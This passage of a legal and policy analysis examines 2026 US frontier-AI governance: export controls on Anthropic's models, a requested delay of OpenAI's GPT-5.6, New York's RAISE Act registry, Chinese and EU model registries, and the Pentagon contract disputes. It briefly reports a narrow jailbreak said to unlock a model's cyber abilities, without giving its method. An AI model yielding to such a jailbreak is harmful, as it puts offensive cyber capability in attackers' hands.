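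The legal basis looks vulnerable in several places. Mayer Brown points out that the department had never before treated a model itself, as distinct from its weights or source code, as controlled technology. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department also said that using software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. A bill before Congress would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that the bill's sponsors think it lacks that power now. The rule on military intelligence applies to particular countries, whereas the letter covered every foreigner. Mayer Brown does accept that the reported abilities of these models give the fear of foreign military use some factual basis.

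### OpenAI waits for GPT-5.6

The next case involved a request without a legal order. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported on 25 June that two White House offices had asked OpenAI to give GPT-5.6 only to a small group of government-approved partners at first. This was the first time the government had asked an American developer to restrict a model before its release. OpenAI agreed. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote publicly that the company had been planning an open launch, so the request changed what OpenAI did.

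In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), its 26 June announcement, OpenAI objected to this kind of process as a long-term default, saying it keeps the best tools from the people who need them. But it accepted the process as "the strongest path to broader availability in the coming weeks". The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the model further, and Altman later described a "collaborative back and forth" with Lutnick and the Treasury Secretary, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began.

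A source told Axios that the government had given OpenAI a "green light" for that release, and Fortune attributes the same phrase to the company, but a White House official says in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that "No such permission is required or granted." The official seems right about the law, since nobody has identified a legal order that a release on 26 June would have broken. Lutnick's remark that his department had worked to "analyze and approve Fable 5", quoted in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, does not refute the official, because Fable was under an actual licence requirement. Still, "de facto licensing" is a fair description of this one release, because OpenAI changed its plans at the government's request and went ahead only after weeks of talks and tests.

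### The framework of August

One delayed release does not amount to a licensing system, but the framework that the order called for could make such delays routine. Few people know what is in it. The White House announced on 3 August that it had finished the framework on time, after Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. The next day, Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only companies taking part in the process would see the details. The benchmarks and the threshold for coverage are classified, but The Next Web points out that the framework itself is not, so the administration chose to withhold it.

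That month five Democratic senators asked for an unclassified explanation of the administration's policy within 30 days. Their letter, *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026), argues that a predictable process for evaluating frontier models "requires a statutory framework".

### What a statute would add

A licensing statute would normally set out what a developer has to show. Lutnick's letter of 12 June contained no test that Fable could pass. Six days later, four members of Congress, two from each party, sent him the twelve questions in the US House of Representatives' *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). The four, who included the FRONTIER Act's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, asked what criteria he would use to lift the control and whether he had judged other companies' models by the same standard. Later models do at least have a classified threshold, which the government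 may share with developers "as appropriate".

There were also no time limits. The control on Fable applied "until further notice", whereas the FRONTIER Act's provisional orders would lapse within 45 days. Both companies waited less than three weeks, but neither could have known this in advance. A developer that doesn't know when it can sell its product has less bargaining power than one that can wait for a deadline.

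Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that the letter to Anthropic cited the danger that Chinese or Russian military intelligence might use the models. This gave Anthropic the legal category but not the facts that put Fable in it. Anthropic complained that the letter gave no specifics and that the company had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. A hearing under the FRONTIER Act would have given Anthropic the information behind the order.

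Appeal to a court is the hardest feature to replace. The Export Control Reform Act exempts the department's decisions from the general statute under which courts review federal agencies. A challenger therefore has to argue that the department exceeded its legal powers or violated the Constitution, and cannot win just by showing that the decision was unreasonable. Legion LegalTech, a customer that built its product on Fable, sued on 23 June. According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026), the company argues that the directive went beyond what the act allows. The government lifted the controls a week later, which lets it argue that the court has nothing left to decide.

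A request is even harder to challenge, because formally the company made the decision, though courts can consider whether the government pressured it. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), a Rhode Island commission had "advised" a distributor that certain books were objectionable and had mentioned possible prosecution. The distributor complied, but the publishers sued. The Supreme Court held that this was unconstitutional censorship even though the distributor was free in theory to ignore the advice. OpenAI could use that precedent only if a court treated releasing a model as speech, and it would have to sue officials whose goodwill it needs for its next release.

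### Emergency power or favouritism?

The best argument for the administration is that it had very little time. Fable was already in public use, and officials believed that the jailbreak gave access to the full cyber abilities of Mythos. If they were right, any delay gave attackers more time with the model. Congress could not have legislated over a weekend, and Obernolte's bill did not appear until six weeks later. Anthropic agrees that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, though through a transparent process set out in a statute.

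Anthropic disputes the danger. It says every model it tested could write the same exploit as Fable, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. Someone with Amazon's report could check this claim, but it comes from the company with the most to gain from it. The shutdown also harmed security, because organisations using Mythos to find and repair their own weaknesses lost it for two weeks.

A danger as great as officials feared would justify acting on 12 June before the evidence was complete, but it would not explain why the framework was still unpublished eight weeks later. The government has a good reason to keep its benchmark secret, because developers could train their models to do well on a published test and attackers could learn what officials look for. Deadlines, procedures and the names of the officials who decide are much less sensitive.

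Critics fear that this much discretion invites abuse. The Center for American Progress describes hypothetical cases in which an administration secretly gives one political party early access to a powerful model before an election, holds back a model while approving one from a competitor in which the President's family has invested, or demands changes to a model's answers about politics as a condition of release. The think tank concedes that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same.

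There is more evidence for the suspicion of retaliation. Anthropic was already fighting the Pentagon over being designated a supply-chain risk. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) called the government's record for that designation "slim". On 22 June, while Fable was still offline, OpenAI updated a cybersecurity model that rivalled Mythos, and Axios' *White House quiet on OpenAI's Mythos-like model* (2026) found much less political pushback. However, that update was part of OpenAI's work with security companies and researchers, whereas Fable was open to the public. The warning about Fable came from Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic. And within days the administration asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6 as well.

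On this evidence, retaliation is possible but unproven. Without published criteria, outsiders cannot check whether the government treated two similar models alike, so even an administration that acted fairly would struggle to prove it.

The FRONTIER Act might not solve this, because it bars other federal restrictions only when they are based on imminent catastrophic risk. Lutnick cited a different danger, diversion to foreign military intelligence, so a future Secretary could argue that the Act still allows the use of export controls. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to require disclosure and judicial review for any restriction on a model, whatever authority the government uses. That would cover export controls, but perhaps not requests that companies accept voluntarily.

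### Why a request can bind

Suppose waiting would cost a developer $10 million and a ban would cost it $100 million. A developer that cares only about money will agree to wait if it thinks refusing carries more than a 10% chance of a ban. Before 12 June, a developer had little reason to put the chance that high, because the government had never used export law to take a model off the market. After that date, a developer had more reason to agree to the same request, even if the official making it threatened nothing.

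OpenAI's conduct fits this account. Two weeks after Anthropic lost both of its models, OpenAI accepted the process as the quickest way to a full release, even though it thought the process was bad. But OpenAI was already showing its plans to the government and might have agreed anyway.

Companies may also gain from taking part. Reddy, in *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*, points out that the government helps choose the trusted partners, which makes participation a competitive asset, and that a developer can find out whether its model is covered only by engaging with the government. He also considers what would happen if a laboratory declined, betting that officials would not escalate. If it faced no consequences, other developers would lower their estimate of the risk of refusing, and the framework would lose much of its force. The government might then feel that it had to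 punish the first refusal to deter others.

Secrecy makes these estimates much less reliable. A developer that knows the threshold can keep a model below it or budget for the tests and the delay, but one that doesn't know has to guess. A cautious company may then hold back a harmless model, while a company with friends in the administration may release a dangerous one and expect to be forgiven. Guessing is hardest for companies outside the process. Fortune (2026) reported in August that smaller laboratories were unhappy about the secrecy.

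Even the companies that have read the framework cannot rely on it, because the executive order creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government. If officials spent 60 days on a model instead of 30, the developer could complain only to those same officials.

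## What does a public registry achieve if it approves nothing?

Unlike the federal framework of August, New York's registry has public rules and gives officials no power to hold back a model. A large frontier developer sends the state a form, and once the form is complete, the company may continue operating, however dangerous its models are. The duty to file comes from section 1428 of the state's General Business Law, which is part of the RAISE Act (New York State Senate, *Large frontier developer disclosure*, 2026).

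### Section 1428, clause by clause

Under the section, no large frontier developer may "develop, deploy, or operate a frontier model" wholly or partly in New York unless it has a current disclosure statement on file and has paid its share of the costs. This requirement, like the similar filing duty in the FRONTIER Act, is not a licence, because DIGIT, the office that keeps the registry, has no ground for refusing a complete statement.

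The word "develop" extends the duty to a company that trains a model in New York and never releases it. Narayan (2026) explains in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* that this matters because laboratories often run more advanced models internally than they offer to the public, sometimes with fewer safeguards.

The statement contains the company's identity, every name under which it does business, and the addresses of its principal office and its New York offices. The section doesn't require the company to list its models or say how many it has. DIGIT could ask for this, because the statement must contain "all the information required by the office".

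A privately held developer must also list everyone who beneficially owns 5% or more of it or did so in the previous five years, so an investor can't avoid being listed by selling its stake just before the filing. For a publicly traded company the threshold is 50%, so a company with widely spread shares may have nobody to list. Federal securities law partly fills this gap, because it already makes investors disclose holdings above 5% in listed companies.

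The names and details of a main contact and two substitutes come next. The main contact receives inquiries about the act from DIGIT and other government bodies.

The company must renew the statement every two years, or earlier if a frontier model changes owners or the reported information changes materially. The section sets no fixed deadline for an early renewal. A developer with a new 6% shareholder would probably have to file again, but could dispute how soon.

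The Department of Financial Services charges large developers for the cost of administering the whole act "in pro rata shares", though the section gives no formula for calculating them. If one company doesn't register, the others may have to pay more, which gives them a modest financial reason to report it to DIGIT.

DIGIT can fine a company $1,000 for each day it fails to file or fails to correct false information, after giving notice and holding a hearing. It can also collect any unpaid share of the costs. A full year without filing would therefore cost $365,000 in fines, which no company of this size would notice. (The penalty clause refers to a "large frontier model", a term that the act never defines. A court would probably take it to mean a large developer's frontier model.)

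A missing disclosure statement may lead to more than the daily fine, because section 1428 leaves other penalties in place. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, the Attorney General's much larger penalties apply when a large developer fails to "publish or transmit a compliant document" required by the act, which arguably includes a disclosure statement.

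New York's Executive Law also lets the Attorney General ask a court to stop persistent illegality in a business. If a judge granted such an order against an unregistered developer, the opening prohibition would have almost the same effect as revoking a licence. But few judges would be eager to shut down a widely used chatbot because its developer hadn't filed a form, and the developer could end the case by filing it.

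DIGIT must publish a list of the developers that have filed, leaving out their contact details. It does not have to name their owners. But the act's exemption from the freedom-of-information law covers incident reports and assessments of internal risk, and does not mention disclosure statements. A journalist could therefore request a disclosure statement, subject to that law's ordinary exceptions.

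DIGIT opened the registration portal on 10 November 2026, and companies have until 1 January 2027 to register. The state may take action against those that don't, but The Paypers, a trade publication, reports that a spokesperson declined to explain how. National Law Review's guide to the act, published after 17 November, names no company that had registered, but this doesn't indicate resistance because no company is late until January. The office is also just starting up. WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines* (2026) reports that the office made its first full-time hire, a deputy director for the RAISE Act, in September.

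### What registration changes for the company

An AI developer may be a group of companies in which one trains the models, another sells access to them and a third owns both. After an incident, each company could argue that another had the duty to report it. Filing a disclosure statement makes this argument harder, because the company that filed has already told the state that it is the large frontier developer. It could still contest the point in court, but it would have to explain its own filing.

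Because the registry also lists contacts, an official who reads about a possible incident on a Saturday has somebody to call, and the company cannot easily claim later that the question went to the wrong department.

The list also helps DIGIT keep track of other duties. Every three months, or on another schedule agreed with DIGIT, large developers must send it a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from the internal use of their models. National Law Review reports that the department's current guidance gives them 30 days after each quarter ends to do so. DIGIT can check the summaries it receives against the list to see which are missing, rather than having to work out every quarter which companies should have sent one.

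Registration also increases the legal risk of some lies. The RAISE Act already forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk, but it excuses those made reasonably and in good faith. Section 1428 does not excuse false information in a disclosure statement on those grounds, although a company that corrects a mistake quickly should owe little. New York's Penal Law also makes it a crime to knowingly file a document containing a false statement with a public office, so a manager who knowingly concealed an owner would personally risk prosecution.

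A public list can reveal who has not registered, but only to someone who knows which companies belong on it. Developers rarely publish how much computing power they use for training, so outsiders such as the research organisation Epoch AI have to estimate it. A company missing from New York's list may be breaking the law, or it may fall below one of the thresholds or keep its models out of the state. Its absence gives DIGIT a reason to ask, but DIGIT can't tell whether there is a breach until the company answers.

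The registry will never list some sources of risk. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) examines developers, from individuals to large corporations, who modify someone else's foundation model. These "downstream" developers can add dangerous abilities or remove safeguards. A small firm that strips the safeguards from a published model would not have to register in New York, because its revenue is too low.

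Registering every downstream developer would produce a list too long for a small office to use. Williams and colleagues expect regulators will need to make the original developers reduce the risks of modification, for example by limiting which changes customers can make. They would add direct duties for downstream developers only where those developers can still raise the risk to an unacceptable level.

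### China tests before it lists

China's registries began with recommendation algorithms, the systems that choose which videos or articles a user sees. Since March 2022, rules have required any provider whose service can influence public opinion or mobilise people to file its algorithm within ten working days of starting the service. The authorities then have 30 working days to register a complete filing and publish it. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the national internet regulator, released the first list of 30 algorithms in August 2022.

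The public sees only part of each filing. Matt Sheehan and Sharon Du found in *What China's Algorithm Registry Reveals about AI Governance* (2022) that companies also had to submit a security self-assessment, which did not appear in the public entries.

The order is different for generative AI. Under measures that took effect in August 2023, a provider whose service could influence public opinion must file and also carry out a security assessment. In practice, providers do both before launch, and the provincial and national internet regulators both examine the application.

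A technical standard of February 2024 describes the assessment. The company keeps a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and tests the model on at least 1,000 of them. At least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a set of questions it should not answer, and refuse no more than 5% of a set it should answer. The standard covers discrimination and privacy, but also political content such as material that undermines state power, so a model can fail for saying something that New York would have no power to forbid.

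By the end of 2024, 302 generative AI services had completed the national filing, 238 of them during that year. The total passed 600 in the autumn of 2025. Applications that use a model already on the list go through a lighter registration with local officials, which 105 completed in 2024. Many companies complete the process, but it is unclear how strict it is because the regulator does not publish how many applicants failed, withdrew or changed their models to pass.

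Although the Chinese term for the procedure means "filing", a company that must wait for its entry before launching effectively needs permission. China's rules also differ from New York's in scope. They exempt organisations that do not offer their generative AI to the public in China, so a laboratory can develop a powerful model for internal use without filing it. New York's rules cover that laboratory if it is large enough and works in the state, but the state does not test its model.

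### Europe lists models

The European Union's AI Act (2024) takes a third approach by registering models instead of companies. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of New York's threshold. The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks after the model passes this threshold or the provider learns that it will. Since companies plan large training runs in advance, the duty to notify can arise before the model is finished.

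A provider can argue in its notification that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk, but the Commission may reject the argument. The Commission can also designate a model as posing systemic risk when nobody has notified it, either on its own initiative or after a warning from a panel of scientific experts. It must publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets.

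If a company fails to notify the Commission that its model qualifies, the Commission can designate the model and add it to the registry anyway. The provider then has to evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft. In New York, the registry's administrators can fine a company for not filing, but section 1428 gives them no procedure for declaring it a large frontier developer.

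A list of models is also more informative than a list of developers. Epoch AI estimated that by June 2025 developers had trained more than 30 models above the European threshold. Someone with a list of those models can compare it with a registry of models and ask why a particular one is missing. New York's list could show a developer as properly registered even if that developer had trained five models that DIGIT did not know about.

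### Fuller registers, and a register of auditors

The idea of a national register predates both systems' rules for frontier models. In July 2023 the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment and the technology publisher Tim O'Reilly published *It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models*. They wanted developers to give the government confidential details such as a model's training and capabilities, so that officials would know what existed before deciding how to regulate it.

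The United States briefly had something similar. An executive order that President Biden signed in October 2023 required companies to report to the federal government on models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The reports had to cover training plans, the protection of weights and safety test results. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. A registry based on a statute is harder to abolish because a legislature has to repeal the statute.

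Elliot McKernon, Gwyn Glasser, Deric Cheng and Hadfield proposed a more detailed design in *AI Model Registries* (2024). The registry would record each model's architecture and size, the computing power and data used to train it, and the results of safety evaluations. Their main sanction, very different from New York's, would be to require third parties to use only registered models, with fines as a secondary measure.

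Even a minimal register could be powerful if business customers and cloud suppliers had to stop dealing with any developer that wasn't on it. A developer can pay a penalty of $1,000 a day indefinitely, but not if it loses those customers and suppliers. The customers would do much of the enforcement, because each could check the public list before signing a contract. They would also suffer if a developer let its registration lapse. A hospital, for example, might have to replace a model it relied on at short notice.

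Registers can also cover the people who check the developers. Under the 2025 text of California's AB 1405, a bill by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, AI auditors would have to enrol with the state's Government Operations Agency before carrying out certain audits. The agency would publish information about them and collect reports of misconduct from the public. Unlike the federal government under the FRONTIER Act, it would not judge whether auditors were competent, so a bad auditor could still enrol. But clients could look up an auditor before hiring one, and complaints from different clients about the same auditor would be collected in one place. The quality of auditors will soon matter more, because Illinois will require independent compliance audits of frontier developers from the start of 2027, according to The Paypers.

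### Does compulsory disclosure change what companies do?

The longest-running evidence comes from the US Toxics Release Inventory, which Congress created in 1986 after a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands. Factories must report how much of each listed chemical they release, and the government publishes the figures for each plant, but the law sets no limit on the releases. Between 1988 and 1999, reported releases of the chemicals listed throughout fell by about 45%.

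Investors noticed the figures. James Hamilton's *Pollution as News* (1995) studied 436 listed companies that appeared in the first release, in June 1989, and found that they lost an average of $4.1 million in value on the first day, after accounting for market movements. Shameek Konar and Mark Cohen's *Information as Regulation* (1997) found that the 40 companies whose shares had fallen most later cut their emissions more than others in their industries. This is consistent with publicity putting pressure on managers, although these companies might have faced more pressure anyway.

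The 45% figure is much weaker evidence. Congress tightened the Clean Air Act in 1990, which meant many plants had to cut some of the same emissions anyway. Plants also stop reporting a chemical when they use less than a set amount, even if they still release some of it. Lori Bennear calculated in *What Do We Really Know?* (2008) that this reporting threshold could account for up to 40% of the reported decline in Massachusetts.

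Some of the reports may also have been wrong. Scott de Marchi and James Hamilton (2006), in *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data*, compared the factories' figures with measurements from government air monitors. Large reported reductions did not always match the measurements, and statistical patterns in the reported figures for lead and nitric acid suggested inaccurate reporting.

Later studies had better comparison groups. A 1998 federal rule required water suppliers to give customers an annual water quality report, and larger suppliers had to mail it. In *The Impacts of the "Right to Know"* (2008), Bennear and Sheila Olmstead examined 517 suppliers in Massachusetts from 1990 to 2003. Suppliers that had to mail the reports reduced their total violations by 30% to 44% and their more severe health violations by 40% to 57%. Most households cannot switch water suppliers, so the reports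 probably worked through complaints, political pressure or embarrassment rather than lost sales.

Mines provide a useful test of publicity alone. Since 2010, American companies that report to the securities regulator have had to include their mines' safety records in their financial reports, even though the mine-safety agency already published these records online. Hans Christensen and colleagues (2017) compared the affected mines with those of other owners in *The Real Effects of Mandated Information on Social Responsibility in Financial Reports*. Safety citations fell by 11% and injuries by 13% relative to the comparison group, apparently because the requirement put known facts in front of investors.

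This evidence supports compulsory disclosure, but it gives little direct support to section 1428. In each case, readers learned how much harm or how many violations a particular company or plant was responsible for, and could often compare it with others. New York's list shows only that a company has filed. Incident reports would reveal more, but the state will not publish them company by company.

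The transparency reports that developers must publish with new models are closer to the toxics inventory. They name the company and, for large developers, summarise the results of risk assessments. But each developer designs its own assessments, so readers cannot compare two reports as they could compare two factories' lead emissions. DIGIT could make the incident figures more useful by publishing the number of incidents per developer, if the legislature allowed it. But this would penalise the companies that report most honestly, at least until someone could check the others.

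### Is the register only paperwork?

The objection has some force. New York already knows that OpenAI exists, and a developer can comply fully with the registry while its safeguards fail. Registration may also mislead the public if a company advertises that it has "registered with New York" and customers think the state has approved it.

Britain's company register shows how unreliable an unchecked list can become. In 2013 the businessman Kevin Brewer registered a company and listed Vince Cable, then the minister responsible for the register, as a director without his knowledge. Brewer wanted to show how easily the register accepted false information, and he told the authorities what he had done. In 2018 they prosecuted him for this and a later false registration, and he had to pay more than £12,000. The government called it the first successful prosecution of its kind. Parliament did not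 give the registrar broader powers to query and reject information until 2023.

New York's task is much easier than Britain's, because the British register contains millions of companies and few developers anywhere meet both of New York's thresholds. One competent official could check every filing against company accounts and news reports in a few days. The companies cover DIGIT's costs, so it should be able to afford that official. If DIGIT still accepts false entries, the cause will be a lack of effort or will.

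Experts will also read the information. The state's new research centre at Binghamton University will work with DIGIT to review developers' safety frameworks, Infobae reports. The centre will bring together more than 80 researchers and test AI systems independently, according to SUNY's *Gov Launches New AI Research Institute* (2026). This partly answers the objection, because a false or empty claim is riskier when specialists are likely to read it. But Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models* notes that the centre can study only what companies disclose publicly, which leaves out unreleased models.

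The RAISE Act lets DIGIT share incident reports and summaries of internal risk assessments with other government bodies, including those outside New York, and the shared copies stay exempt from freedom-of-information requests. Narayan suggests that states could exchange such reports without passing new laws, through a secure platform that financial regulators already have. New York could then alert an official in a state with no frontier AI law to a danger, but the official would need some other legal power to act on it.

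## What can contracts make a developer do, and who can enforce them?

A hospital can use New York's registry to identify a developer, but it would get the right to demand something of that developer from a contract, not from the filing. Investors, cloud companies, insurers and government departments can also negotiate contractual rights, and a developer can agree to limits that no legislature has enacted.

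### What turns an agreement into an obligation

In American law a contract normally needs an offer, an acceptance and consideration, meaning that each side gives something in return for what it gets. For example, a hospital pays, and the developer supplies a model and promises to report incidents within 72 hours. The terms must also be definite enough for a court to tell whether someone has broken them. A promise to "agree on suitable safeguards later" usually fails that test. The parties can also avoid creating a legal obligation by stating in the document that it is not legally binding.

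Business customers have a growing reason to ask for safety terms. Jonathan Tam of the law firm Baker McKenzie notes that federal policy relies mostly on voluntary arrangements such as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, while several states impose firmer duties. He advises companies to review their contracts with AI developers for safety and reporting obligations.

The usual remedy for breach is damages, which are meant to put the claimant where it would have been if the other side had performed. They do not take account of harm to anyone else. Suppose the developer reports a fault nine days late, and the hospital spends $400,000 correcting records that the model produced in those nine days. The hospital can claim this sum if such a loss was foreseeable when the parties signed, a limit that comes from the English case *Hadley v Baxendale* (1854). But software suppliers often cap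 their liability at one year's fees. If the hospital pays $150,000 a year, such a cap would leave $250,000 of its loss uncovered.

A court can instead order the developer to do what it promised. American and English courts do this only when money would be an inadequate remedy, and they are reluctant to make orders they would have to supervise for years. A judge might well order a developer to hand over a test report, but would be unlikely to order it to "evaluate new models rigorously".

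The customer can also end the contract if the breach is serious enough. This is often the quickest remedy because no judge has to approve it. Its effect on the developer depends on how much the developer needs that customer, and few developers would change their plans to keep one hospital group.

### Why an injured outsider usually cannot sue

In *H.R. Moch Co. v. Rensselaer Water Co.* (1928), a water company had contracted with a city to supply water to its fire hydrants. A fire destroyed a warehouse, and the owner sued, claiming the company had failed to provide enough water. New York's highest court dismissed the suit. The company had made its promise to the city, and the court would not assume it had also accepted potentially crushing liability to every resident.

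American courts now ask whether the parties to a contract intended to benefit the outsider or did so only incidentally. They are especially cautious about letting outsiders sue when one party is the government. In *Astra USA v. Santa Clara County* (2011), drug manufacturers had agreed with the federal government to limit the prices they charged certain clinics. The Supreme Court held that the clinics could not sue over alleged overcharging, even though the price limit existed for their benefit, because Congress had left enforcement to the government.

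A patient harmed by an AI model would face the same obstacle if she relied on a safety clause in somebody else's contract. She might still sue the developer for negligence, but she would have to prove that it owed her a duty of care and had been careless. Showing that it had missed a contractual deadline would not be enough.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Safety terms can come from the developer as well as the customer. In the most important contract dispute so far, the developer wanted to keep restrictions that the customer wanted to remove.

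In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's usage policy for defence work permitted offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The US District Court for the Northern District of California described this policy as "a purely contractual limit". Anthropic could not see the Pentagon's prompts or the risk score that a monitoring system gave each one, and it could not alter or switch off a model after delivering it. If the Pentagon had broken the terms, Anthropic would probably have learned of it only from a contractor, a leak or the news.

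That autumn the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk or possibly use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused on 26 February.

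Nobody disputes that the Pentagon was then free to buy from someone else, as an ordinary customer would have done. But on 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. On 3 March Hegseth formally designated it a supply-chain risk. The Pentagon also cancelled its contracts with Anthropic, according to an appeals court order reproduced by The Volokh Conspiracy (2026). Anthropic gave the California court unrebutted evidence that the measures could cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars", at least ten times the full value of the July agreement. The Pentagon's bargaining power therefore came mostly from what it could do outside the contract.

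Hegseth had relied on two statutes, and two courts have reached opposite results. On 27 August, the California court set aside the designation under the older statute, which concerns the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a military system. Judge Rita Lin held that openly insisting on a contract term is neither sabotage nor subversion. She also found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and had denied it a fair chance to respond beforehand. The evidence included an email that a Pentagon under secretary sent Anthropic the day after the formal designation, saying that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. Under her ruling, the Pentagon can still end its contracts lawfully.

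The other statute, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, is broader. It covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it. On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld Anthropic's exclusion under this act by two votes to one. According to The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, the majority held that Anthropic manipulates Claude when it trains the model to refuse certain tasks, whatever its motive. Anthropic had pointed out that it has no remote "kill switch". The court replied that the Pentagon cannot use systems "trapped in amber" and that Anthropic shapes every new version, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The majority also found no retaliation, because the Pentagon had acted over the contract term Anthropic refused, not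 its advocacy.

Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, thought that "manipulate", read in light of the surrounding words, should cover only subversive or deceptive acts. She warned that the government could now designate any contractor that enforces a restriction the government dislikes. The National Law Review adds that the majority's reasoning could reach a software supplier just because it can cut off customers who don't pay. This would seriously weaken contracts as a way to limit what governments do with AI, because suppliers ordinarily respond to a breach by stopping supply, and under this reasoning the ability to do so may be grounds for excluding them.

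Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, defends the Pentagon's position by arguing that a military customer faces too much uncertainty if a critical supplier reserves control over lawful uses of its product. That is a good reason for the Pentagon to choose another supplier. It also gives some support to keeping Claude out of contractors' work for the Pentagon, since Claude would remain in their systems even if the Pentagon itself changed supplier. But it does not justify Hegseth's announcement that contractors could do no business at all with Anthropic. The government's lawyers conceded that no statute authorised such a ban.

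In a brief, seventeen former national security officials have urged the D.C. Circuit to reconsider, arguing that no company can keep a commitment to safe development if any safeguard the Pentagon dislikes may lead to a designation (MeriTalk, *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*).

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, expects the full court to rehear the case because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors'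 work for it, but the ruling does not bar Anthropic from the rest of the federal government (ETV Bharat, 2026, *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk*).

### What OpenAI agreed with the Pentagon

OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon on 27 February, the day Anthropic's deadline expired. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) includes extracts from the contract. These permit use for "all lawful purposes", the phrase Anthropic had refused, but with restrictions, including a ban on using the system to independently direct autonomous weapons where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control".

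Since the Pentagon writes its own policy, it might be able to narrow this restriction without OpenAI's consent. OpenAI answers that the contract refers to the laws and policies in force when the parties signed. The extracts cite a 2023 weapons directive by date, but in a sentence about testing. The wording on human control is undated, so the Pentagon could argue that it refers to whatever its policy is at any given time.

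Within days, after widespread criticism, Altman announced that OpenAI had negotiated stricter language on surveillance, The Intercept (2026) reported. The amendment of 2 March provides that the system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals", consistent with applicable laws. The word "intentionally" may allow surveillance that is a by-product of another use. Public pressure brought about the change, but the same two parties could loosen the clause just as quickly, and they would have a reason not to announce it if the project were classified.

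OpenAI is much better placed to detect a breach than Anthropic was. It supplies the model only through the cloud, runs its own filters on it and has security-cleared staff working with the government. OpenAI says it could terminate the agreement if the Pentagon broke the terms.

Terminating the contract might be harder than it sounds. The standard disputes clause in federal procurement contracts requires the contractor to keep working while a dispute is pending, though OpenAI's agreement may have different terms. Courts generally do not order the federal government to perform its contracts, and OpenAI would have little financial loss to claim if the Pentagon used its model to watch Americans. The people under surveillance would have the strongest interest in enforcing the contract, but they are not parties to it. The Center for American Progress also argues that, before signing, OpenAI "took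 note" of what happened to a competitor that insisted on its terms.

OpenAI's filters can block a forbidden use while it is happening, which Anthropic could not do. Under the majority's reading in the D.C. Circuit's later ruling, that ability could also make OpenAI meet the definition of a supply-chain risk. The Pentagon accepted the filters in February 2026, but a future Secretary might object to them.

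### The attorneys general and OpenAI's restructuring

OpenAI began as a nonprofit, and state attorneys general supervise charitable assets on the public's behalf. The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI was incorporated, and California, where it is headquartered, therefore had influence over its plan to restructure. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), OpenAI's first proposal would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business. After more than a year of review, OpenAI settled on a plan that kept the nonprofit in control.

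In October 2025 Delaware issued a "Statement of No Objection", and the California Attorney General (2025) signed a memorandum of understanding with OpenAI "on behalf of the People of the State of California". Mondaq lists the main commitments to Delaware. The nonprofit alone appoints and removes the directors of the new for-profit company. That company must put public safety and security ahead of its shareholders' interests, and OpenAI must notify the Attorney General before any major governance change. The nonprofit also keeps a safety committee that can halt the release of a model.

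These commitments fill the largest gap in private contracts, because an attorney general acts for the public and does not have to show a financial loss. Both attorneys general can use their existing powers over charities, so enforcement does not depend entirely on whether a court treats the documents as contracts. Some of the commitments are much easier to check than others. An attorney general can easily find out who appointed a director, but she would struggle to show that the board gave too much weight to profit when it approved a particular model, unless she obtained the board's internal papers or a director came forward.

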